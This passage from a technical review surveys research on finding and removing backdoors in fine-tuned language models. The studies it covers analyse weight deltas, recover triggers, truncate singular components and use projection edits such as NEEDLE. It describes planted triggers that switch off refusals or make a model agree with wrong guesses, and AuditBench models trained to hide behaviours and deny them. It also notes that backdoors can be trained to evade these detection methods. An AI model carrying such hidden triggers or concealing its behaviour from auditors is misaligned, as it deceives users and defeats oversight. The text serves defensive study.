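The J++-lens ranked a relevant word in its top ten in five of the six cases. To test whether this reflected the behaviour or only the training prompts, Petrowitsch and colleagues also trained a control for each model on the same prompts, including the trigger, but always with the normal answer. For the first four models in the table, the lens did not rank the behaviour's words highly in the control, so their ranking in the original models came from the new answers.

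A backdoor that removes a behaviour is harder to detect than one that adds a behaviour. The last two models stop refusing harmful requests when the prompt contains "BadMagic", and their harmful answers share no vocabulary, so the researchers had to score words that disappear from the triggered answers, such as "sorry", "cannot" and "illegal". But the control for these models had also been trained to refuse, and refusal words ranked highly in its delta too. With full fine-tuning, these words ranked slightly higher in the backdoored model than in the control. With LoRA there was no difference, so the first-place rank in the last row of the table shows that fine-tuning changed refusal but gives no evidence that a trigger switches it off.

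The LoRA model did better than the fully fine-tuned one under the J++-lens and slightly worse under the logit lens, so the table doesn't show that LoRA's restriction to a few directions makes its deltas easier to read. The comparison is also weak, since the two models had different learning rates and numbers of training passes, the LoRA backdoor worked less well, and each model was trained only once.

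A more serious limit is that triggered examples made up between 20% and 50% of the training data for all of these models, including half of the 1,252 examples used for the fully fine-tuned WeightWatch models. In the gardening model, the rhyming answers might be one in a thousand training examples. The largest components would then mostly represent gardening, and Petrowitsch and colleagues note that the trained behaviour could be in smaller ones. A developer can also train a model to keep a behaviour while leaving little trace for these methods to find, so a model may still have the behaviour when they find nothing.

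### Finding the words that the delta reads

The other side of the delta should hold traces of the trigger. *A Backdoor Trigger Is Legible in Fine-Tune Weights* tests this on small models that answer questions about capital cities and agree with the user's wrong guess after a trigger phrase. The method asks how strongly the delta acts on each word in the vocabulary:

σ(k) = ‖ΔW x(k)‖

Here x(k) is the vector that a matrix receives when the model reads token k, measured in the original model and averaged over five neutral sentence openings. The score is the length of the delta's response to x(k), averaged over the matrices through which a layer's attention or MLP reads the residual stream. This delta is the suspect model's weights minus those of a clean fine-tune of the same original, which removes some of the changes that any fine-tuning would make.

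The raw score is nearly useless even so. Two unrelated clean fine-tunes gave the tokens scores with a correlation of 0.78, which means that most of the score reflects the original model. The method therefore compares each token with its own history:

z(k) = (σ(k) − μ(k)) / s(k)

μ(k) and s(k) are the mean and standard deviation of the token's score over pairs of clean fine-tunes. Suppose the delta stretches the input for "the" to length 9 and the input for "marlinspike" to length 6. If clean pairs typically give 9 ± 1 for "the" and 1 ± 0.5 for "marlinspike", then "the" gets a z of 0 and "marlinspike" gets 10. The method takes each token's highest z over layers 0 to 8 and returns the top token, ignoring punctuation and very short fragments.

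The method returned a word or word piece from the trigger phrase in all 14 ordinary backdoored models for which the study counted this result. Eight were versions of SmolLM2-360M and six of GPT-2-medium, each with about 360 million parameters. The result is less broad than the count suggests because the study trained each trigger phrase two or three times, so the 14 models contained only six different phrases. The training data also included decoys, such as "Quartz tally:" for the trigger "Quartz ledger:", which appeared as often as the trigger but came with honest answers, so the method could not succeed just by detecting an unusual phrase at the start of a prompt. Without the comparison to clean fine-tunes, the method found none of three triggers that it otherwise found every time.

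Petrowitsch and colleagues instead searched for triggers by taking the four largest read directions of each matrix that reads from the residual stream and ranking the vocabulary by how closely each token's internal state matched one of them in the first eight layers. The trigger ranked first or second for "BadMagic", classical music and Elon Musk. For the other two models it ranked 811th and 112th, while "hate" and "whale" ranked first. The matrices also read the model's own answers during training, and words that appear in every triggered answer dominate the weight change.

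The trigger also ranked highly in their controls, in the same three cases, although it had no effect on the controls' answers. This seems to conflict with the decoy test, in which the trigger outranked equally common phrases. Both results would make sense if training leaves some trace of any unusual word and a stronger trace of a word on which the answer depends, because a control has no word of the second kind to outrank the harmless trigger. A high rank in a single delta therefore isn't enough to show that a word triggers a behaviour. Finding out requires adding the word to ordinary prompts.

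### Why a trace does not locate the cause

A trace of a behaviour can appear in weights that the behaviour does not need, and it can remain after the behaviour is gone. *A Backdoor Trigger Is Legible in Fine-Tune Weights* reports that restoring every scanned weight to its original value left the attack success rate at 0.97. It also reports that the method still ranked a trigger token first in a version of Qwen2.5-0.5B after further training on clean data had destroyed the backdoor.

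This can happen because each training step adjusts every trained matrix that the marker's signal passed through and that could have reduced the error, even if the finished model doesn't need the adjustment. Layers that do the same job will therefore all show a trace. After later training breaks a connection in a later layer, the model stops rhyming, but the early layers can still respond to the marker.

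The figure of 0.97 means that the other weights are enough to produce the behaviour, but the restored ones may still contribute to it. The published scan covers only the matrices that read from the residual stream in layers 0, 2, 4, 6 and 8, so restoring those would leave the layers in between fully fine-tuned. When the study restored whole layers from the bottom up, it took 7, 9 and 15 layers to remove the behaviour in three different models. The trace was in the right region of the model, but it did not identify the specific weights to delete.

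A rank-one edit that projects out the recovered word's direction in layers 0 to 5 reduced the mean attack success rate across 17 backdoored models from 1.00 to 0.14. Accuracy on untriggered questions also fell, from 0.87 to 0.82. The edit met the study's own criteria for attack success, accuracy and fluency on 14 of the 17 models. In one of the other three, the scan had picked "capital", a word from the ordinary questions. One further pass of training on clean data, which a developer might try first, left the success rate at 0.99.

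For comparison, projecting out a random word lowered the mean success rate to 0.65, so part of the edit's effect came from simply disturbing the early layers. Subtracting a general direction for agreeing with the user, at full strength, lowered the rate to 0.03 but also cut accuracy on untriggered questions to 0.67, which makes it close to suppression.

The edit worked almost as well when the study confined it to layers 0 to 3, even though restoring the original weights required at least seven layers. So the edit probably stops the early layers from processing the trigger word at all, which keeps the signal from reaching later layers, rather than undoing what fine-tuning did. If so, the model would also lose some of its ability to process the word in ordinary sentences.

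An input filter that deletes the trigger word from the prompt would have the same drawback, and it worked about as well as the weight edit. On six trigger phrases in SmolLM2-360M, the triggers' mean success rate was 0.05 with the filter and 0.10 with the edit, while accuracy on untriggered questions was 0.88 with the filter and 0.86 with the edit. The edit's one advantage is that it stays with the model when someone redistributes the weights, whereas every user would have to install the filter.

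### Localisation and the best place to edit

Researchers met the same problem earlier, when they tried to change facts stored in language models. *Does Localization Inform Editing?* (2023) found that locating a fact with causal tracing, a common method, is a poor guide to where an edit will work. Causal tracing corrupts the part of a prompt that names the subject, then restores the model's internal state one layer at a time. If restoring a layer's state brings back the right answer, that layer carries the information.

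Restoring a state tests whether information passes through a layer on its way to the answer. An edit only has to change the answer, which it can do by acting before or after that layer, or by overwriting the result. In the gardening model, the signal from "marlinspike" may pass through layer 10, but an edit at layer 3 could stop it from forming, and an edit at layer 20 could cancel the rhymes.

Many localisation papers supported their claims by editing the location they had found and checking that the behaviour changed. *Does Localization Inform Editing?* points out that this leaves three questions open: whether edits work better where the localisation signal is stronger, whether the location is necessary for the behaviour, and whether editing another location would have worked better. Answering these questions requires editing other locations too, including some with a weak signal, and comparing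 the results.

Researchers can localise a trigger in attention heads and still learn little about the weight delta. In *Uncovering Hidden Triggers*, Yu, Zhou and colleagues traced backdoors in fine-tuned language models to particular heads. Disabling about 3% of all heads reduced the attack success rate by more than 90%. They also combined the outputs of these heads into a single vector. Adding this vector at one point in the model raised the success rate to nearly 100% on prompts without the trigger, and a reverse intervention lowered it to nearly zero on prompts with the trigger.

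Shifting the behaviour in both directions is stronger evidence of a cause than a trace in the weights. However, the test acts on the model's running computation, and disabling a head removes everything it does, including what it did before fine-tuning. A head that always carried information from the start of a prompt to where the answer begins would be essential to the backdoor even if fine-tuning never changed its weights. In that case, the head's delta would contain nothing to edit.

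The concentration in a few heads is also compatible with the finding that no four-layer window was necessary in the model trained to agree with wrong guesses. Researchers can choose which heads to disable from anywhere in the model, so 3% of the heads may be spread over many layers. A behaviour that survives the loss of any one group of neighbouring layers may still depend on a few heads in different groups.

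### Confining the behaviour during training

If ordinary fine-tuning spreads a behaviour over more weights than it needs, a developer could try to train it differently from the start. Lin, He and colleagues (2026), in *Crafting Reversible SFT Behaviors in Large Language Models*, compress a fine-tuned behaviour into a small part of the delta, which they call a carrier. They multiply the delta by a mask M of zeros and ones, entry by entry:

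W = W₀ + M ⊙ ΔW

A mask of all ones gives the fine-tuned model, and a mask of all zeros gives the original. Each row and column of a matrix has its own switch, and an entry of the delta is kept only if the switches for its row and column are both on. For example, if two of four rows and one of three columns are on, 2 of the 12 entries remain. Training minimises the number of switches left on while keeping the task error below a fixed limit ε, and it also adjusts the remaining entries of the delta.

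Adjusting the weights together with the mask gave a carrier 2.4 to 2.9 times as sparse as masking a finished delta did. Ordinary fine-tuning therefore seems to use more of the weights than the behaviour requires, which is consistent with other researchers' difficulty in removing a trigger by restoring a few layers.

Lin and colleagues tested the method on four chat models with 0.6 to 8 billion parameters. The behaviours included answering "I don't know" to everything, refusing harmful requests and writing in the style of Shakespeare. The researchers then trained a sequence of 20 input vectors that, placed before a prompt, pushes a compressed model's outputs back towards those of the original model. They call this sequence a trigger, although it switches the behaviour off. The compressed models kept their behaviours without the trigger, and with it they came consistently closer to the original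 model than ordinary fine-tunes given the same treatment.

They describe the carrier as necessary for the behaviour by construction, which is true because every weight outside it has its original value, so resetting the carrier restores the original model. But the same is true of the complete delta of any fine-tune. The carrier is useful only because it is small, and its small size doesn't show that every part of it is necessary. The method also gives no direct way to separate one fine-tuned behaviour from another. If the gardening model went through this process with all its training data, the rhymes and the gardening advice could end up in the same rows and columns.

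Most importantly, the developer has to make the behaviour removable during training. Someone who plants a backdoor has no reason to do this, and a user who downloads the finished model usually lacks the training data needed to compress its delta afterwards.

### Parameter decomposition as another basis

Like singular value decomposition, parameter decomposition splits a weight matrix into rank-one pieces, each with a read direction and a write direction. It trains the pieces so that they sum to the original matrix and so that as many as possible can be switched off on any given text without changing the model's output. One version also searches for the combinations of supposedly irrelevant pieces whose removal changes the output most, and trains the pieces to reduce that change. Unlike singular components, the pieces need not be orthogonal and can outnumber the matrix's rank, so a behaviour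 that singular components would mix with another can have its own piece.

Parameter decomposition builds a causal test into the search. If its training succeeded, a component that is active on some text should affect the model's output on that text. Singular components are ranked only by size, so the researcher has to test afterwards whether the model uses them.

There is some evidence that such pieces are useful for editing. In a language model with 67 million parameters, rescaling a single piece that responded mainly to German reduced the model's predictions of German text to chance. Predictions of French and Spanish were nearly unaffected, but predictions of Italian got worse because the piece was less specific to German than its description suggested. An editor has to check for this kind of overlap in any basis. The edit also suppressed German everywhere, so it doesn't show whether a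 piece could separate a trigger from the behaviour it switches on.

Zhong and Raghunathan mention parameter decomposition as an alternative to their method and note that researchers have yet to show that it scales. Unlike the singular value decomposition, it also needs data, because it learns from text which pieces matter. If that text never contains "marlinspike", nothing in the training rewards giving the response to that word its own piece, and an auditor who doesn't know the trigger can't make sure that the text includes it.

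## Experiments that remove or keep components of the delta

A trace in the delta suggests where fine-tuning stored a behaviour. Testing whether the model uses those weights means removing them, or removing the rest of the delta, and running the model again. For a trigger-conditioned behaviour, the ideal experiment would start with a language model that had learned something useful as well as the trigger. It would edit a few singular components of the delta, then test the model with and without the trigger, on prompts that call for the behaviour and on prompts that don't. No published experiment appears to do all of this, but two come close.

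### A marker in film reviews

Sun and Troitskii (2026), in *Shortcuts in the Tail*, fine-tuned language models to classify film reviews as positive or negative. They put a fixed string in front of every negative review in the training data, so the models learned to answer "negative" when the string was there and "positive" when it wasn't. In the test set, they put the string in front of half of the positive reviews and half of the negative ones, so that it no longer predicted the sentiment and all four combinations of string and sentiment were covered. The behaviour here is answering "negative", which is correct only for negative reviews.

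The fine-tuned Qwen2.5-0.5B labelled only 51% of the test reviews correctly. Its accuracy was 83 points higher on reviews that followed the training pattern (roughly 92%) than on reviews that broke it (roughly 10%). The original model, which had not been trained on the trigger string, scored about 88%, with almost no gap between the two groups.

Sun and Troitskii then split the delta of every weight matrix into singular components, kept the k largest and discarded the others:

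W′ = W₀ + σ₁u₁v₁ᵀ + … + σₖuₖvₖᵀ

With 20% of the components left, this top-k truncation closed only about 24% of the gap. With 5% left, accuracy rose to 87% and the gap fell to about 4 points. Accuracy and the gap moved together towards the original model's values, so the edit gradually reverted the model to its original behaviour. Restoring the original weights would have worked slightly better, because the string predicted the label perfectly and fine-tuning had taught the model nothing else.

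Such a model has no useful training to preserve, such as gardening advice, so the experiment can't show whether truncation would separate that training from a trigger. But the largest fifth of the components preserved about three quarters of the gap, which shows that the response to a planted marker can be in the large components.

### Removing the direction of a word

The models in *A Backdoor Trigger Is Legible in Fine-Tune Weights* learned an ordinary task as well as a trigger. However, the study's edit removes the direction of a word rather than a singular component of the delta, and the study uses the delta only to help choose that word.

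The result depends heavily on which trigger token's direction the edit removes. Three of the models had the trigger "Zenith protocol:". Before the edit, they agreed with the user's wrong guess on all 24 triggered prompts and answered 21 of 24 untriggered prompts correctly. Removing the direction for "protocol" ended the agreement and left the untriggered score at 21. Removing the direction for "Zen" left the trigger fully working and cut the untriggered score to 7 in one model and 5 in another, because that direction overlaps with those of ordinary words.

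Removing "Zen", "ith" and "protocol" together did even more harm. One model then agreed with the wrong guess on every triggered prompt and answered only 2 untriggered prompts correctly, although it still answered 20 of 24 bare questions correctly. It had apparently started to agree with the user with or without the trigger.

The automatic version of the edit followed the same pattern across 17 models. Removing the two top-ranked words instead of one raised the mean attack success rate from 0.14 to 0.18 and lowered accuracy on untriggered questions from 0.82 to 0.73. Removing three words raised the attack success rate to 0.30 and lowered accuracy to 0.61. A guarded version that drew on the top five words had an attack success rate of 0.04 and an accuracy of 0.87. With this version, fifteen models met the study's criteria for attack success and accuracy, but only nine also met its limit on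 lost fluency.

The study measured how often the edited models still agreed with a wrong guess, but not how often they named the right capital. A model that answered every triggered question with a different wrong city would count as cured. The study had also used the 17 models' triggers to develop its method, so the edit might do worse on new triggers.

Other work on triggered language models is further from the ideal experiment. Kim and colleagues protect refusals while removing a backdoor, but they project a direction out of whole matrices. *Curvature-Guided Module Localization for Low-Rank Detoxification of Backdoored Large Language Models* (Raftari, Mahdavi and colleagues, 2026) proposes a weight repair that avoids retraining the full network. The method first uses activation patching to look for the modules that pass on the trigger's effect. This means copying internal states from one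 run of a model into another and checking how the output changes. Like causal tracing, patching finds where information passes, which is not necessarily the best place to edit.

### Keeping one component per matrix

The best evidence that the largest components can encode a hidden behaviour comes from AuditBench, a set of 56 language models that researchers built to test auditing tools. Each model has one of 14 hidden behaviours, such as giving only positive feedback to Anthropic researchers while treating everyone else normally. The builders implanted each behaviour in two ways, with documents that describe it or with chat transcripts that demonstrate it. They then used one of two methods to train each model not to admit to its behaviour. All the training used LoRA.

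*SVD on Weight Differences for Model Auditing*, a research post, starts from the stable rank of these deltas:

stable rank = (σ₁² + σ₂² + …) / σ₁²

Most matrices in the AuditBench deltas had a stable rank between 1 and 2. For example, a matrix with singular values 3, 1 and 1 has a stable rank of 11/9, or about 1.2, because its largest component is much larger than the others. The post's hypothesis is that the largest component holds the hidden behaviour and the smaller ones hold the training against confession. If so, keeping only the largest component of each matrix should give a model that has the behaviour and will talk about it.

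To test this, the researchers truncated all 56 deltas to rank one and gave each model 15 prompts inviting it to reveal unusual behaviours. OpenAI's GPT-5 read the answers and proposed ten possible behaviours, and the audit succeeded if one of them was right. Audits succeeded for 85% to 98% of the models trained on documents, but only 18% to 38% of those trained on transcripts. The average success rate was higher than for any other tool tested on AuditBench, though this method, unlike the others, needs the original weights.

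The low score for transcripts doesn't show that truncation lost the behaviour, because the models trained on transcripts confessed only 10.5% of the time even before any training against confession, compared with 59% for those trained on documents. Truncation could at best undo the later training, so a model that could never describe its own habits would still be unable to do so.

The test also provides little evidence about triggers, because it scored the models' descriptions of themselves and not their behaviour. With the full delta, the model that flatters Anthropic researchers produced a bland answer about sometimes hedging too much. With the rank-one delta, its output was that it might be overly agreeable with users who claim certain professional affiliations. So the largest components kept some information about the condition, but the experiment didn't check whether the truncated model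 still gave other users honest feedback. The method also missed context-dependent behaviours most often.

The post compares truncation with other auditing tools, but not with keeping the second component or shrinking the whole delta by the same amount. Either could also have weakened the training against confession, so the claim that the two kinds of training occupy separate components remains a guess, and the post describes it as unverified.

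AuditBench is a favourable case, since each model has exactly one hidden behaviour. The researchers also tried a model that had learned to exploit 52 biases in the system that scored its answers. With one component per matrix, the audit found none of the biases. With either two or three components per matrix, it found three biases. In the three-component audit, the auditing model also worked out that the biases came from the scoring system.

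Low-rank truncation can switch on a dormant behaviour, so an edit meant only to simplify a delta needs the same tests as one meant to repair it.

### Discarding the small components

AuditBench models learned their behaviours from data designed to teach those behaviours, but language models also pick up shortcuts by accident. In one dataset of online comments, comments that mention certain identity groups are more often labelled toxic, so a model trained on it learns to treat the mention as a sign of toxicity. Like a trigger, the mention pushes the model towards one answer, but less reliably.

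In their main experiments, Sun and Troitskii studied such shortcuts by fully fine-tuning three models of 0.5 to 7 billion parameters on four datasets. In the three datasets other than the film reviews, when two texts share many words, the model takes this as a sign that they agree or mean the same thing. For all four datasets, Sun and Troitskii measured the gap in accuracy between examples where the shortcut gives the right answer and examples where it misleads.

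Truncation to between 5% and 20% of the components reduced the gap by 23% to 68% across all 12 combinations of model and dataset, and lowered accuracy by less than two points. These are best cases, because the researchers chose the share of components to keep for each combination from the same results that they report. The paper's headline claim of a fivefold reduction is larger than its table supports, since a 68% reduction is about threefold.

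Two controls show that the order of the components matters. Keeping the smallest components instead of the largest made accuracy collapse faster than the gap closed, and keeping a random selection gave results between the two. Training a low-rank LoRA model from the start didn't help. Across ranks from 16 to 256, LoRA models either relied on the shortcut about as much as the full fine-tune or failed to learn the task properly.

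Sun and Troitskii conclude that the task mostly occupies the large components and the shortcut the small ones. This structure isn't visible in the singular values themselves. The spectra looked nearly the same on all the datasets, including the film reviews, and it took 73% to 78% of the components to hold 90% of the delta's squared size. Nor do the results rule out a duller explanation. Any truncation also moves the model back towards the original, which may not have had the bias, and the paper leaves open how much of each improvement came from this. One way to find out is to shrink the whole delta uniformly, which moves the model back without choosing between components:

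W′ = W₀ + αΔW, with α between 0 and 1

Abro and Tahir (2026) made this comparison in *Spectral Unforgetting* for a different problem. Fine-tuning often damages abilities unrelated to the new task. After they trained Qwen3.5-4B on medical questions, its score on a school mathematics test fell from 93.0% to 1.1%. They attribute such damage to noise from training on small random batches, which accumulates in the weights because nothing in the training objective removes it.

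DG-Hard estimates the largest singular value that noise alone could produce, and deletes every component whose singular value is below a cut-off slightly above that estimate. For a square matrix, the cut-off is about 2.86 times the median singular value. If a matrix has singular values 12, 7, 3, 1.5, 1.2, 1 and 0.5, the median is 1.5 and the cut-off is about 4.3, so only the components of size 12 and 7 are kept. The rule leaves a delta from low-rank LoRA unchanged, because nearly all of its singular values are zero, which makes the median and the cut-off zero too.

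Abro and Tahir fine-tuned two models of three to four billion parameters on seven tasks each and tested every resulting model on nine unrelated tasks. Scores fell by at least three points in 30 of the 126 cases and rose by at least three in 55. On average, DG-Hard restored 81% of the lost score and kept 73% of the gains, while uniform shrinking restored 76% and kept 56%. Both methods kept about 97% of the accuracy on the trained task. For the collapse in mathematics, uniform shrinking recovered slightly more of the loss than DG-Hard, 92% against 88%.

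Choosing components by size therefore has some advantage over plain reversion, mainly because it keeps more of what fine-tuning improved, but the advantage depended on the model. On a score that balanced unrelated abilities against the trained task, DG-Hard beat uniform shrinking in six of the seven comparisons with Qwen and tied in the other. With Llama-3.2-3B, uniform shrinking did better in four of the seven and tied in two.

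Scoring losses and gains separately, like the four-cell test, guards against mistaking a reverted model for a repaired one. One rival method restored 87% of the lost score, more than DG-Hard did, and would look like the best repair on that measure alone. But it also erased all the unrelated gains and kept only 78% of the accuracy on the trained task, so it had mostly reverted the model.

DG-Hard also restored some refusals of harmful requests. Fine-tuning Llama on a common-sense reasoning task lowered its refusal rate from 88.0% to 75.5%, and DG-Hard raised it to 84.0%. But the medical fine-tune raised Qwen's refusal rate from 95.0% to 99.5%, and DG-Hard lowered it to 91.5%, below the original model's rate.

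### Large or small components

The hidden behaviours in AuditBench survive in the largest components, while shortcuts and accidental damage fade when the small components are removed. One explanation could account for both results. When many training examples push the weights in the same direction, the changes add up and produce large components. A behaviour that the data were designed to teach should therefore appear in large components, while noise and cues that help only some of the time should appear in small ones. Sun and Troitskii propose a similar explanation as a working hypothesis. Testing it would require varying how often a trigger appears in training and measuring which components change, which none of these studies did.

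If the account is right, a planted trigger will usually be among the large components, because attackers and researchers tend to plant triggers in a substantial share of the examples. The film-review marker is consistent with this, and so is Zhong and Raghunathan's report that a delta's largest directions match what the model newly learned. Discarding the small components would then leave the backdoor in place. DG-Hard can't distinguish a planted behaviour from the task, since the training data rewarded both. If a fully fine-tuned gardening model saw "marlinspike" in a fifth of its examples, DG-Hard would probably restore some of its lost mathematical ability but leave the triggered rhyming intact.

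When a trigger appears in one of every thousand examples, its component could be anywhere in the order. Few examples contain the trigger, but each one produces a large error until the model has learned to respond to it.

A component's size σ is also an imperfect measure of its effect, because its output is σ multiplied by its match with the input. A component with σ = 1 and a match of 10 adds 10 units, while one with σ = 5 and a match of 0.5 adds 2.5. If the marker strongly activates a few hidden units, a small component that responds to those units can have a larger effect on triggered prompts than the largest component. An editor who knows the trigger can compute this product on triggered and untriggered prompts and rank the components by the difference, which uses more information than ranking by σ alone.

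### Necessity and sufficiency

Deleting a component and keeping only that component test different things. Liao, Bao and Cao (2026), in *Reversion, Retention, and Semantic Intervention*, define a measure for each. Let A be a model's accuracy and C a part of the delta. Reversion sets C back to its original values and leaves the rest of the fine-tune in place:

necessity cost = A(fine-tuned) − A(fine-tuned, with C reverted)

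Retention keeps C and reverts everything else:

recovery = [A(original, with C added) − A(original)] / [A(fine-tuned) − A(original)]

A recovery of 1 means that C alone gives the full improvement. The two measures can combine in four ways:

| | Keeping only C produces the behaviour | Keeping only C does not produce it |
|---|---|---|
| Reverting C removes the behaviour | C carries the behaviour by itself | C works only together with other changes |
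| Reverting C leaves the behaviour | Other changes can do the same job | The test gives no sign that C matters |

When two matrices in the gardening model each add 4.8 in response to the marker, the model still rhymes if one is reverted, and keeping one is enough. If each adds only 2.4, on top of the 1.4 from any gardening question, the total is 6.2 and the model rhymes. With only one of them the total is 3.8, which is below the threshold of 4, so reverting either matrix stops the rhyming and neither is sufficient alone.

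Liao and colleagues tested these measures on CLIP, a model that matches images with text but does not generate text. Their fine-tunes had no trigger. They trained the last six layers of CLIP's image encoder to classify financial charts, flowers, satellite photographs and aircraft. They compared the updates to the MLPs with the updates to the matrices that determine what an attention head outputs, which they call the value-output (VO) weights. Drops in accuracy are given in points.

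| Task | Accuracy before and after fine-tuning | Cost of reverting VO | Recovery from VO alone | Cost of reverting MLP | Recovery from MLP alone |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Charts | 13.6%, 98.5% | 0.0 | 81% | 1.4 | 99% |
| Flowers | 78.7%, 99.0% | 1.5 | 55% | 5.0 | 86% |
| Satellite photographs | 47.0%, 97.7% | 1.0 | 87% | 2.4 | 96% |
| Aircraft | 31.1%, 74.3% | 6.1 | 43% | 12.7 | 68% |
| Flowers, smaller model | 69.7%, 97.4% | 3.0 | 44% | 12.4 | 81% |

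On charts, reverting the VO updates did not reduce the improvement, but keeping only those updates recovered 81% of it. The MLP updates could produce nearly all of the same improvement, so each set compensated when the other was missing. The removal test alone would have wrongly suggested that the VO updates did nothing. The researchers had expected the VO updates to recover at most 25% of the improvement, but the updates recovered more than that in all five settings.

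The redundancy also held for single images. Liao and colleagues found that, of the images the original model had got wrong, the share that both partial models got right was 81% for satellite photographs but only 25% for aircraft, where the two groups of updates also had higher necessity costs. Accuracy did not capture the full effect of reverting the VO updates, which reduced the margin between the right answer and the next best one in every setting, including on charts, where no accuracy was lost.

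The same limit applies to the test in which restoring every scanned weight in a backdoored language model did not remove the backdoor. Finding out whether the changes to those weights can produce the behaviour alone would require keeping them and reverting the rest. If they can, a repair would have to remove both them and the later changes that have the same effect.

The exploratory LessWrong post *Function vectors as a model diffing tool* reports the opposite pattern. It studies versions of Qwen2.5-7B and Llama-3.1-8B that others had fine-tuned to give bad medical advice. Copying 17 attention heads from the original model, about 2% of the heads in either model, was enough to make one of the fine-tunes safe. Copying the fine-tuned heads into the original model didn't make it unsafe. The heads' updates were therefore necessary but not sufficient for the unsafe behaviour, as happens when a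 behaviour depends on several changes acting together.

This case is convenient for repair because an editor needs to undo only one link in the chain. But the bad advice was unconditional, so the experiment doesn't show whether reverting heads could remove a trigger and leave the behaviour available elsewhere. The author also found a single direction in the difference between the models. Removing it from the bad model partly repaired that model. Adding it to the safe model eliminated the model's preference for safe over unsafe answers, with the margin between their scores falling from +25.1 to −0.2, yet 9 of its 15 written answers were still safe. The margin exaggerated the effect here, whereas in CLIP it revealed an effect that accuracy missed, so an editor needs to check both the scores and the written answers.

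*ProjLens* reports that a small part of the delta passed both the keep and remove tests. The study fine-tuned only the projector of LLaVA-1.5-7B, a model that answers questions about images, and planted four backdoors by poisoning 10% of the examples. The triggers included a coloured patch and an oil-painting style. The projector's delta looked full-rank, but adding a low-rank part of it to the clean projector produced the backdoor, with an attack success rate of 89.1%. Removing that part raised the model's utility from 6.01% to 65.57%.

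The second result looks more like repair than suppression. The model with a planted refusal answered 66.67% of questions correctly when the image had no trigger. If the two scores measure the same thing, the edited model did almost as well with the trigger as the unedited model did without it. However, training had changed only the projector, which is the only path from the image to the language model, so there was little opportunity for the redundancy that appears when fine-tuning changes every layer.

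The projector's largest component responded to clean images as well as triggered ones, pushing both in the same direction by an amount that grew with the length of the input vector. On clean images, the probability of the planted refusal rose from 13% to 51%, although the model almost never refused. Triggered images seem to have crossed a threshold that clean images only approached. In such a case, a read-side edit would have no separate trigger direction to remove, so deleting the component would be better.

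A fine-tuning delta can also be treated as a single vector, called a task vector, without splitting it into components. *Backdoor Unlearning by Linear Task* (2025) applies this idea to backdoors in vision-language models such as CLIP. Subtracting a vector that held only the trigger's effect would leave the rest of the fine-tune alone, but subtraction also removes anything else the vector holds. The method's success therefore depends on how well the vector isolates the trigger.

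### Controls of matched size

A random control should change the weights by as much as the real edit does. In each setting, Liao and colleagues compared the VO weights with ten random subsets of the delta, each with as many weights in every layer as the VO set. The VO weights recovered more of the improvement in loss (a measure of how improbable the model finds the right answers) on the evaluation images than any of the random subsets did. But the researchers matched only the number of weights, not the size of the changes. If fine-tuning had changed the VO weights more than most, that alone would have given them an advantage.

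They also removed individual directions from models that kept only the VO updates. In all five settings, removing directions whose meaning matched the task reduced the recovered accuracy more than removing random directions did. These edits removed each direction from the whole weight matrix, not just from the delta. In the charts model, the fine-tuned weights wrote about 28 times as much along the chosen directions as the delta did, so most of what the edit removed was there before fine-tuning, and the edit's effect doesn't measure what the delta contributed.

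Comparing the trigger word with only one random word can be misleading. In *A Backdoor Trigger Is Legible in Fine-Tune Weights*, removing the trigger word's direction raised the model's perplexity, a measure of how badly it predicts text, by 1%. Removing a random word's direction raised it by 23%, but for a different random word the increase was only 3.6%.

Random noise is also too mild a control for an edit to a delta. The same study trained eight backdoored models with layers 0 to 12 frozen, then added noise to those layers, matched in size to the changes from an ordinary fine-tune. All eight kept an attack success rate of 1.00. Adding changes of the same size from a harmless fine-tune instead destroyed the backdoor in four of the eight. Random directions rarely line up with anything the model computes, whereas the changes from a real fine-tune do. Researchers who delete one component to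 remove a trigger should therefore compare the result with that of deleting other real components of similar size from the same matrix.

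## Experiments that project a behaviour direction out of the weights

An editor who has only the fine-tuned weights can't delete a component of the delta. If they know the trigger, they can still measure the direction in which it shifts the model's internal state and edit the weight matrices so they no longer write in that direction. Kim and colleagues designed NEEDLE, which projects the direction out of whole matrices, for a defender in this position who also lacks the training data.

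### How NEEDLE builds its edit

The method takes 100 ordinary prompts and makes a copy of each with the trigger inserted. The backdoored model answers all 200. For each layer, the method averages the residual stream over the tokens of each answer and then over the answers, which gives a mean μₜ for triggered prompts and μₒ for ordinary ones. The backdoor direction b is their difference, minus the part that lies along μₒ, scaled to length one:

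δ = μₜ − μₒ

b ∝ δ − (μₒ·δ / ‖μₒ‖²) μₒ

Averaging over the whole answer is important. When Kim and colleagues estimated b from the last token of the prompt, simply removing it left the attack success rate at 100% in one model and 9% in the other. When they averaged over whole answers, the rates were 5.5% and 2.5%.

For the false refusal, the triggered answers are refusals and the ordinary answers are not, so the difference between them would mostly measure refusal in general. The method instead feeds the model the same ordinary answer after both versions of the prompt, so that only the trigger differs.

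NEEDLE also estimates which directions the model uses to refuse harmful requests. It pairs 100 refusals with 100 compliant answers to other harmful prompts of the same kind. The difference between the two averages gives one direction, and a singular value decomposition of how the individual pairs' differences vary around it gives three more. These four orthogonal directions form the columns of a matrix R.

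The edited matrix W* should write nothing along b and exactly as much as before along the refusal directions:

bᵀW* = 0

RᵀW* = RᵀW

Both conditions hold if the edit removes the backdoor by pushing only along u, the part of b that lies outside the refusal directions:

W* = W − u(bᵀW) / ‖u‖², where u = (I − RRᵀ)b

Suppose a matrix outputs (2, 1), where the first entry is the component along the refusal direction, and the behaviour direction is b = (0.6, 0.8). The output's component along b is 0.6 × 2 + 0.8 × 1 = 2. Plain projection subtracts 2b and leaves (0.8, −0.6), so the refusal component falls from 2 to 0.8. NEEDLE uses u = (0, 0.8), which is b without its refusal component, and subtracts (0, 2.5) to leave (2, −1.5). Both methods remove the component along b, but only NEEDLE keeps the refusal component at 2.

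Protecting the refusal directions requires a larger edit. If c is the cosine similarity between b and the protected directions, the protected edit is 1/√(1 − c²) times the size of the plain one. It is 9% larger at c = 0.4 and almost twice as large at c = 0.86. If b lay entirely within the protected directions, u would be zero and no edit could meet both conditions.

Keeping RᵀW fixed preserves refusal only if the matrix still receives the same internal vector, and edits to earlier layers change that vector. NEEDLE therefore works upwards from layer 12 to layer 34. At each layer it edits the attention and MLP writers, runs a set of harmful and harmless texts through the partly edited model, and measures how far the stream has drifted along the refusal directions:

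d = Rᵀ(h_backdoored − h_edited)

It then adds a small correction VC to the MLP writer, where V = R − u(bᵀR)/‖u‖². Since bᵀV = 0 and RᵀV = I, the correction can restore refusal without writing along b again. The matrix C predicts the drift from the MLP's internal vector z, and the method fits it by ridge regression:

minimise Σ ‖Cz − d‖² + λ‖C‖²

The MLP has more hidden units than the texts provide observations, so many matrices C would fit the drift perfectly. The penalty on the size of C selects one with small entries.

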